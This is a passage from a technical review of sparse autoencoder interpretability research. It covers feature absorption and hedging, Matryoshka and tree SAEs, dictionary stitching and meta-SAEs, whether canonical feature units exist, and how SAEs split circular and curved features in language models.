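These rates are probably underestimates. The measure misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together and cases where the main latent is only weakened. It also can't be applied after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information from the word to the position where it will answer.

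The trend with sparsity is what we would expect if the sparsity penalty produces splitting. But raising L0 does not fully solve the problem, because the letter latents then activated on many words that began with other letters. The best L0 also differed between letters. Z, which is rare, did best at the lowest L0, and other letters at around 30 to 50.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known cure is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and requires several groups of them, each containing the one before, to rebuild the activations without help from later latents. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to do this alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

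loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

In the one-child example, suppose the parent latent is the only latent in the inner group. If it is active on all 100 tokens, its reconstruction lacks only the comma part on 20 of them, so the total squared error is 20. If it is inactive on commas, both parts are missing on those 20 tokens and the error is 40. Because of this extra error, absorption increases the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is large.

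This worked well on the first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" when the researchers enlarged an ordinary dictionary from 300 latents to 1,000. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and another for female names that still fired on "Lily".

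The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70 per cent against 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train. At larger L0s, the language model's predictions were about equally good when it ran on either SAE's reconstructions. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) identifies a softer form of absorption that remains in Matryoshka SAEs, in which the parent latent stays active but its value tends to fall as the child's rises. A measure that counts only inactive parents would miss this.

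### Hedging in small dictionaries

A more serious problem with nesting is that the inner groups are small dictionaries, whose latents can blend features. In the one-child example, a single latent with the pure parent direction leaves a squared error of 20. Turning its direction slightly towards the comma reduces the total error to about 15, because the error falls more on commas than it rises on other punctuation. The best single latent is therefore a blend that matches neither feature exactly.

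Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and produced it in a one-latent SAE with the same proportions of parent and child. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. The effect also occurs without a hierarchy. If one feature tends to be absent when another is present, the latent for the second acquires a negative amount of the first. Increasing the sparsity penalty didn't help in either case, because the reconstruction error causes the effect.

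To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 latents and trained it further. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They subtracted the change expected by chance and compared the result with an SAE that received the same extra training but no new latents. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one example, an older latent for "rel", an attribute that links a web page to style sheets and other files, lost part of its direction when a new latent for style sheets appeared.

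Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, which complicates comparisons between small and large dictionaries. A broad latent in the small dictionary may already contain parts of several narrower features, in which case its disappearance from the large one is not simply the loss of a clean general feature.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. In a toy model with three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, making each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger group gave better results on splitting and several other measures than both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE.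 No single weight can balance every parent and child, because the right balance differs from pair to pair.

### Choosing the wrong L0

An SAE with a large enough dictionary can also mix features if it is limited to too few active latents at a time (a low L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, whereas at 18 many latents were still correct.

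The failure at low L0 came from the training objective, which favoured the wrong dictionary. When the researchers limited a dictionary of the true features to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, while the mixed dictionary's was 2.73. They also proved that, below the true L0, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, because the correct dictionary would score worse than the mixed one.

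The researchers suggested looking for the right L0 by measuring how similar the decoder directions are, since mixtures of the same features point in similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so much of the published evidence on splitting may come from SAEs that are too sparse.

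It is less clear that one correct L0 exists. In the earlier first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the latents were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

### Trees and end-to-end training

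*Tree SAE* makes the hierarchy explicit by assigning child latents to parents and setting a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. A parent's own children therefore can't replace it on a token, though a latent without an assigned parent still could. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each level of the tree is trained to reconstruct the activations together with the levels above it. During training, the method periodically moves unused children to parents that are often active or leave large reconstruction errors.

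On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, the tree did about as well as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and its reconstructions were better. Its main drawback was that many latents were dead, because a child can't learn while its parent is inactive. The study also shows that a rule based on activity can easily produce a false family. One latent was active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another, for "Republican" and "Democrat", was active only when the time latent was weakly active, so it counted as a child of that latent, although the two have no evident connection in meaning.

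In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the model. They trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same, and kept the sparsity penalty. This end-to-end training doesn't reward the SAE for representing details of the activations that don't affect the predictions.

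They compared three SAEs for GPT-2 small that harmed its predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE had 69 latents active per token and the end-to-end one had 28. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was also 0.166 lower in the end-to-end SAE. The researchers treated this as a sign of less splitting, since latents that have split tend to point in similar directions.

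However, the end-to-end SAE's output led to quite different activations in later layers, so the model may have been reaching the same predictions through different computations. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third version that also had to match those later activations. It used 37 latents per token and kept the later activations much closer to the original model's, but it lost most of the reduction in similarity. Its latents were only 0.04 less similar to their neighbours than the ordinary SAE's. End-to-end training of either kind took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training.

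This method should remove splits that don't affect the output, but it has no obvious effect on the reduction in activations in the punctuation example. If the model uses both the parent and the child, a merged latent preserves the predictions as well as two separate ones and still needs only one activation.

### Where the number of features levels off

If the training objective causes splitting, a suitable penalty might stop it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network had learned three tasks, each of which was to report whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Such a simple problem limits how many meaningful features the network could have.

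The researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the number of neurons and several values of λ. Instead of counting latents, they calculated an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is latent i's share of all activation. Ten equally active latents give F = 10, while a latent that is hardly ever active adds almost nothing.

With λ at 0.1 or somewhat above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, so splitting did stop in this network when the penalty was adequate. At 0.01, F kept rising across all the sizes tested, which the researchers attribute to arbitrary splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

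This apparently contradicts the first-letter results, where sparser SAEs split and absorbed more, probably because the two experiments measured different things. A weak penalty does little to stop an SAE from spreading one feature's activity over many latents, which raises F. A strong penalty favours merging features that occur together, which can lower the number of active latents. The parity SAEs also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, so this test could hardly have detected the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found, which requires the two sets of weights to differ. The levelling-off is good evidence against unlimited splitting in a small network with a known task, but it doesn't show that the remaining latents are the right ones.

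### The hierarchy in the cure

Matryoshka and tree SAEs restore general latents by assuming that the model's features form a hierarchy. This assumption is safe on the first-letter task, but elsewhere a broad latent in a Matryoshka SAE is weak evidence for a broad feature in the model. The SAE's inner group would contain broad latents even if the model had no general features, because a small group reduces its error most by covering many tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* leaves open whether SAEs should impose a hierarchy during training or researchers should look for one afterwards, and suggests fixing the upper levels while letting the lower ones emerge.

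The activations alone can't show whether the model in the five-child example has a general punctuation feature. Suppose it has only five separate features, one for each mark, whose directions are similar because the marks have similar effects. Each direction could equal the sum of the parent and one child in the original example, and the 100 activation vectors would then be exactly the same in both cases. An ordinary SAE would find five narrow latents and a Matryoshka SAE could also find a general one, but neither result would show whether the model itself has the general feature.

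Interventions can provide the missing evidence. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the "short" latent, the latent stopped affecting the model's spelling, so the model was using a direction that "short" shared with other words beginning with S. A similar test for punctuation would remove the shared direction from all five latents and check whether the model lost an ability that applies to every mark but kept the abilities specific to each mark.

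## The view that no dictionary gives the one correct set of features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs of any size are unlikely to find canonical units. If so, a better training method may not find the right dictionary even if it fixes the problems caused by the sparsity penalty. By canonical units they meant a list of a model's features that is unique (no different list would do as well), complete (it omits nothing that the model represents) and atomic (none of its features is a combination of simpler ones).

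With such a list, researchers would know what to look for in a model, whatever their purpose. They first hoped that the units would be neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). SAE latents looked more promising because many have one clear meaning, unlike most neurons, and because Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implied that a large enough dictionary would contain every true feature. But a latent with one clear meaning can still be divisible, as "red triangle" can be divided into "red" and "triangle".

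Uniqueness is already in doubt because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that separate training runs of one large SAE shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties, with one method for each.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can add a latent from one SAE to another and measure whether the reconstruction improves. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching. Suppose the smaller SAE leaves an error r = x − x̂ on some token. The new latent has value f and a direction d of length one. Ignoring a tiny adjustment to the constant offset, adding it changes the squared error by

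change = f² − 2f(r · d)

Here r · d is the component of the error along d. If the smaller SAE missed the latent's information completely, r · d equals f and the squared error falls by f². If the smaller SAE already captured it, r · d is zero and the squared error rises by f², because the stitched SAE adds the same information twice. The squared error stays the same when r · d is half of f. A latent that improves the reconstruction may therefore carry some information that the smaller SAE already captured.

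The researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with twice as many latents as the one before, from 768 to 98,304. All eight were trained on activations from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) just before layer 8. They shared the same data and sparsity penalty, and their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Dictionary size was therefore almost the only difference between them, whereas the astrophysics dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues compared differed in other ways too.

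Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller one. They called a latent novel if this was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it was above. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, give the results of adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

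| Type of latent | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

In this pair, 43 per cent of the larger SAE's latents were novel and 57 per cent were reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask's summary gives overall shares of about 35 and 65 per cent. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

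One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE, with similarities of only 0.30 to 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect". When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE's latents evidently couldn't make up for the lack of a "make sure" latent.

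Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. The researchers linked every pair of latents with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented much the same information with fewer active latents. The researchers moved step by step from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest. The same procedure worked for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

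In some of the linked groups, a latent in the larger SAE was close to several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to separate latents for "blue" and "square". This didn't look like splitting, so the researchers suspected that larger SAEs also combine features.

### How much stitching depends on the cutoff

Bussmann and Leask acknowledged that the 0.7 cutoff was somewhat arbitrary. For Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4, because that was roughly where adding a latent stopped helping. The share of novel latents therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed property of a model. However, the difference between sizes is too large to be chance variation in training. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of the latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cutoff.

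Latents with similar directions may not have similar activity, but in these GPT-2 SAEs the two measures agreed fairly well at similarities above 0.5, and adding the latents tested the classification directly. Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries without a cutoff. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activity, then match all the weight in one dictionary to the weight in the other so that the weighted average difference between matched latents is as small as possible. In an idealised elevenfold split, if the family is matched separately, this matches the parent's whole weight to its eleven children, even though each child looks like a poor match on its own. In a full dictionary, some of that weight could be matched to other latents instead.

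Stitching also measures only reconstruction. Later layers may respond to two perpendicular directions in the same way, so a latent can add information about the activations that doesn't affect the model's output. A novel latent therefore shows that the smaller SAE describes the activations incompletely, but does not show that it lacks a feature the model uses.

### Dividing latents with a meta-SAE

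To test indivisibility, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which they called a meta-SAE. Its training data were the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs, with no text or activations. It had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, or about one for every 21 latents, and used four of them per direction on average. The latent for Albert Einstein came apart like this, with each part multiplied by its own weight:

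Einstein ≈ science and scientists + famous people + space and astronomy + German + electricity + words starting with a capital E

The latent for rugby divided into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system divided into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

Overall, the meta-latents explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. This is far more than chance would give, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space would capture only about 5 per cent of another random direction. But the remainder is still large, with a length of about 0.67 for a typical direction of length one. In Einstein's case, the remainder could be noise, or it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

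The researchers also checked whether the parts made sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five descriptions matched the latent. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers described random latents, so knowing that the right answer involved science would often be enough to pick the description of the Einstein latent.

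Many meta-latents had directions close to those of latents in the SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate. They could therefore describe latents in the larger SAE as combinations of latents that a smaller SAE had learned.

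The sparsity penalty encourages this composition because a text that mentions Einstein nearly always involves a scientist, a famous person and something German.

Together, the two experiments make it hard to choose a dictionary size. The smaller SAEs are incomplete, but that alone doesn't contradict the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues, which was about an unlimited dictionary. However, the larger SAEs needed for completeness contain latents that seem to be divisible. If, as a commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post added, any one dictionary will split some features too finely and be too small to include some rare ones, then no size is right for all features.

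Bussmann and Leask combined SAEs of different sizes by starting with the 768-latent SAE, adding only the novel latents from each of the next six sizes, and retraining the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, this "Frankenstein" SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But it also used many more latents per token. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of about that size, so the lower error may have come mostly from the Frankenstein SAE being less sparse.

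### Whether the parts are more basic

A meta-SAE is also an SAE with a limit on how many meta-latents it can use, so its training favours learning common combinations, just as the training of the original SAE does. "Famous people", for example, may itself be a combination. The result also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could give every latent its own meta-latent and divide none of them, whereas with 2,304 it has to use directions that many latents share.

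Shared directions don't prove that latents are combinations. Suppose a model has ten features that are indivisible by assumption, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each direction can then be written as

dᵢ = √0.5 c + √0.5 sᵢ

where c is common to all ten and the sᵢ are perpendicular to c and to one another. A meta-SAE with one meta-latent for c would explain half of each direction's squared length, close to the 55 per cent that Leask and colleagues found. The ten features would appear to divide, although the model never uses c separately. This is the kind of cluster that Bricken and colleagues expected the true features to form.

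Interpretable parts strengthen the case for composition, because c might not have a recognisable meaning. But similar features usually have something recognisable in common, whether or not the model represents it separately. The test suggested for punctuation could be used here too, by removing the "German" part from the Einstein latent and checking whether the model loses only information about Einstein's nationality.

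Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to make latents less divisible by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The main SAE pays a penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily:

penalty = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction d, and σ sets how close d̂ must be to d for d to count as easy to reconstruct. The penalty falls from near 1 to near 0 as the reconstruction gets worse. On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' on-off activity by 7.5 per cent but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. To check the latents' meanings, Levinson tested whether a language model, given only a written description of a latent, could tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

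These gains are modest, and the resulting latents were narrower than before. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the jointly trained SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A latent for "let" became three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. The penalty produced something much like ordinary splitting, although one might have expected indivisible latents to be broad components like "scientist" and "German".

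The new latents weren't always clearer either. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, and its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Separating the two meanings of "cookies" in Gemma 2 9B worked better, as the food latent scored 0.55 compared with 0.49 for the original. When Levinson made the penalty stronger, latents on GPT-2 large became more correlated than in the ordinary SAE, and the reconstruction error rose by up to 20 per cent. Levinson argues that some directions are similar because of real shared structure in the data, which a strong penalty destroys.

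### Completeness at a larger size

None of these experiments rules out a complete dictionary larger than the ones tested. The biggest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained had 98,304 latents, while one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, had 34 million. The first doubling of their dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by 18 per cent, but the last reduced it by only 6 per cent. The smaller gain could mean that few features remained to be found, or that the remaining ones were too rare for one more doubling to capture many of them.

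*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* examines the limit mathematically for an ideal dictionary that is not restricted by its encoder. The argument extends the punctuation example to single data points. If an activation vector needs two latents, a new latent pointing in that vector's direction can rebuild it equally well with a smaller penalty. With unlimited latents, this can be done for every vector, so one optimal solution has a latent for each data point, much like the infinite dictionary that Gao and colleagues imagined.

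The limit can be much smaller when the data are simple. One latent can represent every vector that lies on the same ray, meaning a half-line starting from the dictionary's constant offset. In one test, the data formed a cross in two dimensions and the dictionary had room for 30 latents, but it used only four, one for each arm. The penalty also leaves some room for error. In a loss with the penalty written as 2λ‖z‖₁, an extra latent can't help once

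max ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ λ

so that no vector's reconstruction error is longer than λ.

A complete dictionary may therefore exist, in the sense that adding latents no longer improves the loss. However, its size would depend on λ and on the training text, and its latents would represent whole activation vectors, except where those vectors point in the same direction. Growing the dictionary to that size would mean its latents were no longer indivisible.

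### What a failure of SAEs can show

The model could still have privileged features that SAEs fail to find. Several theorems describe conditions under which the data determine the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that this holds for the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, even when the number of features isn't given in advance. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse. At lower sparsity, SAEs recover some features too weakly or not at all.

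These conditions exclude many cases of splitting. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the recovery result for extreme sparsity also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. A cluster of similar features, like the ten in the example above, breaks that assumption.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, instead require that for any latent, there are two inputs that share that latent and no others. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" can't meet this requirement, because any two inputs about labradors also share "dog". If a model's features form a hierarchy, an SAE could therefore fail to recover them even though the model has a definite set.

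The SAE's design is another possible cause of failure. Nelson and colleagues point out that finding the best sparse combination is hard even when the dictionary is known, and that the simple encoder in most SAEs may be unable to do it. They also observe that testing whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts requires already having those concepts. They therefore study whether separate training runs agree. Agreement is necessary for recovering a true set but not sufficient, because two runs could agree perfectly on the five merged punctuation latents from the earlier example.

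Evidence for privileged features would more likely come from what the model does with them. The weight-based method of Bushnaq and colleagues is one attempt to find such evidence. It is unsettled whether any method can uncover the one true description. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "the ontology question" of interpretation versus truth among the field's open problems.

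### Choosing units for a purpose

Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommended that researchers who want such units try other methods, and that everyone else choose a dictionary size to suit the task. They acknowledged that their methods do not identify canonical units or the best dictionary size for a given task, and that they had studied only two language models.

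Their own task tests gave little guidance on dictionary size. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, for example by language or review sentiment, the effect of size varied between datasets. In a second test, targeted probe perturbation, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though not at every step up in size. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the standard version of this test too unreliable for evaluating SAEs, so that trend now looks less reliable.

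In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that researchers had demanded complete sets of indivisible units without first saying what the units were for. The paper instead starts from a set of concepts that someone wants to explain, at a chosen level of detail. A dictionary is complete if it covers that set, and a latent is indivisible if the explanation doesn't require breaking it down further. "Einstein" could then be a good unit for explaining how a model answers questions about famous people but a poor one for explaining how it stores nationality.

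On this approach, a dictionary can be the wrong size only relative to a particular set of concepts. If it has fewer latents than concepts, it must omit some concepts or use one latent for several. If it has more, some latents must be unused or duplicate others. Two researchers with different purposes could therefore need different dictionaries for the same model without either being mistaken. The rule is hard to apply because, as Zhang and Wang accept, nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, so the ideal number of latents remains unknown.

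## The view that the stable unit is a subspace or a curve

The fourth view is that the stable unit is a subspace or a curve, whereas the earlier views mostly assume that each feature has a single direction. A model may represent all the values of an ordered property, such as the day of the week, together in a plane or other subspace of its much larger activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small places the seven days in order around a circle. Each latent in an SAE has only one direction, so the SAE has to use several latents to represent the circle. Two dictionaries may therefore contain different latents for the same circle.

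Any two ordinary features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a plane contains one feature or two. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog an example of the second. A circle can't be divided in either way. A point's horizontal position limits its height to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and both are nonzero on almost all of the circle, so they do occur together.

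### Covering a circle with single latents

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents that point to evenly spaced places on it. Only one latent can be active at a time. The points that the SAE rebuilds worst lie halfway between two latents, at an angle of π/n from each. The best it can do there is to give one of the two latents a value of cos(π/n), which leaves a squared error of

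error = sin²(π/n)

This is never zero, so adding latents always helps. Splitting therefore never ends, although the circle is a single feature.

Allowing two active latents removes the error, because four latents at right angles can then rebuild every point exactly. But adding more latents still lowers the sparsity penalty. To rebuild a point halfway between two neighbouring latents exactly, their values must add up to 1/cos(π/n), which falls towards 1 as the number of latents, n, grows.

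| Latents | Worst squared error with one active | Highest L1 cost with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.02 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved general versions of both results. If a feature has d dimensions and only k latents can be active, with k less than d, the number of latents needed to keep the error below a distance ε grows at least as fast as

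(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Halving ε roughly doubles the number of latents for a circle with one active latent, and roughly quadruples it for a sphere in three dimensions. An extra direction can also lower the L1-penalised loss even when the existing latents already span the feature's subspace. The proof of this assumes that the SAE finds the best possible values for every input, and it doesn't cover TopK.

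In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In this literature, a manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape made up of a feature's values. As the dictionary grew from 4 latents to 8 and then 24, each latent covered a shorter arc. The loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents, and then levelled off. The splitting therefore stopped in practice, but one can learn little about the circle from the number of latents at that point.

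### Whether models use the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility.

They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama only 29, but both did much better on months. To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers changed the activation on the starting day's token, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average across the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole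 activation.

The plane therefore carries the information about the day, but the model might not find the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The answer had begun to form by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25. The model seems to store months and days on the circle and do the sum elsewhere.

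It is also unclear whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

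Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for the day halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. That direction was taken from the difference between late and early times. The model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

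In web text, the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days of the week together. Once the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

If so, seven latents could represent the days, with one active at a time, and there would be no reason for further splitting. The seven days would still lie in one plane, and Engels and colleagues' definition doesn't require a continuous circle. But endless splitting needs a feature with many closely spaced values, so weekdays appear to be a poor example. Gupta and colleagues point out that a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

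### A count that runs along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) provides a better example. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents that respond to this count. The latents' ranges overlap. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

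The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance between the averages. The ten latents could approximate the whole curve because two or three were active at a time, and together these could represent points between their individual positions.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Removing it made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers also took a 42-character line with no room for the next word, "aluminum", and replaced the activation's position on the curve with the average position for other counts. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

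The model also uses the shape of the curve in its calculation. It represents the line width on a similar curve, and some attention heads compare the two by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for any width. Such a rotation would be impossible if the count had only one direction, because a linear operation can only scale or shift a single number. The case for treating the curve as one unit is therefore stronger here than for weekdays, where the model doesn't seem to calculate with the circle.

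The count also provides evidence against endless splitting. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each. They describe this division of the curve as canonical in some sense, and suggest that the start of the line gives the latents a fixed point from which to develop. A circle has no such starting point. They did find some splitting, but it involved a second property, line width. Three latents covered roughly the same counts, but one was active for all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active on lines that were nearly full.

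### How SAEs divide curves in practice

Michaud and colleagues were concerned that common curves might use up latents that could otherwise represent rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, dividing common features more finely often reduces the loss more than adding rare ones. The number of features that a dictionary of N latents represents is then proportional to

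N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

The number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents, N, so the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve or similar shape, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem under most of their rough guesses for α. But these spheres had a fixed radius, and real features also vary in strength. When they varied the radius, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

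The encoder's activation threshold probably explains this. On a circle of fixed radius, a latent with a high threshold can be active on only a short arc. If the radius varies, the same latent is active on a wider arc at large radii and inactive at small ones, so the SAE can't easily assign each latent a narrow range of angles. Engels and colleagues found that the radius varies in the weekday circle, which suggests that real SAEs may divide curves less finely than the idealised circle implies.

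SAEs divide curves among more latents than necessary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined how they represented properties such as age, temperature, colour and year. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the whole curve, with no more latents than the curve's subspace has dimensions, but adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond that number. When the property was the year, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that separate training runs may find different latents partly because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

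This also makes curves hard to recover from a trained SAE. The latents for one curve may point in quite different directions, and grouping latents by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues did, worked poorly in this study. Grouping them by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another worked better.

### Giving each feature a group of directions

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) avoids the need to divide a curve by replacing each latent with a block of several directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Structuring Sparsity*. Its reconstruction is

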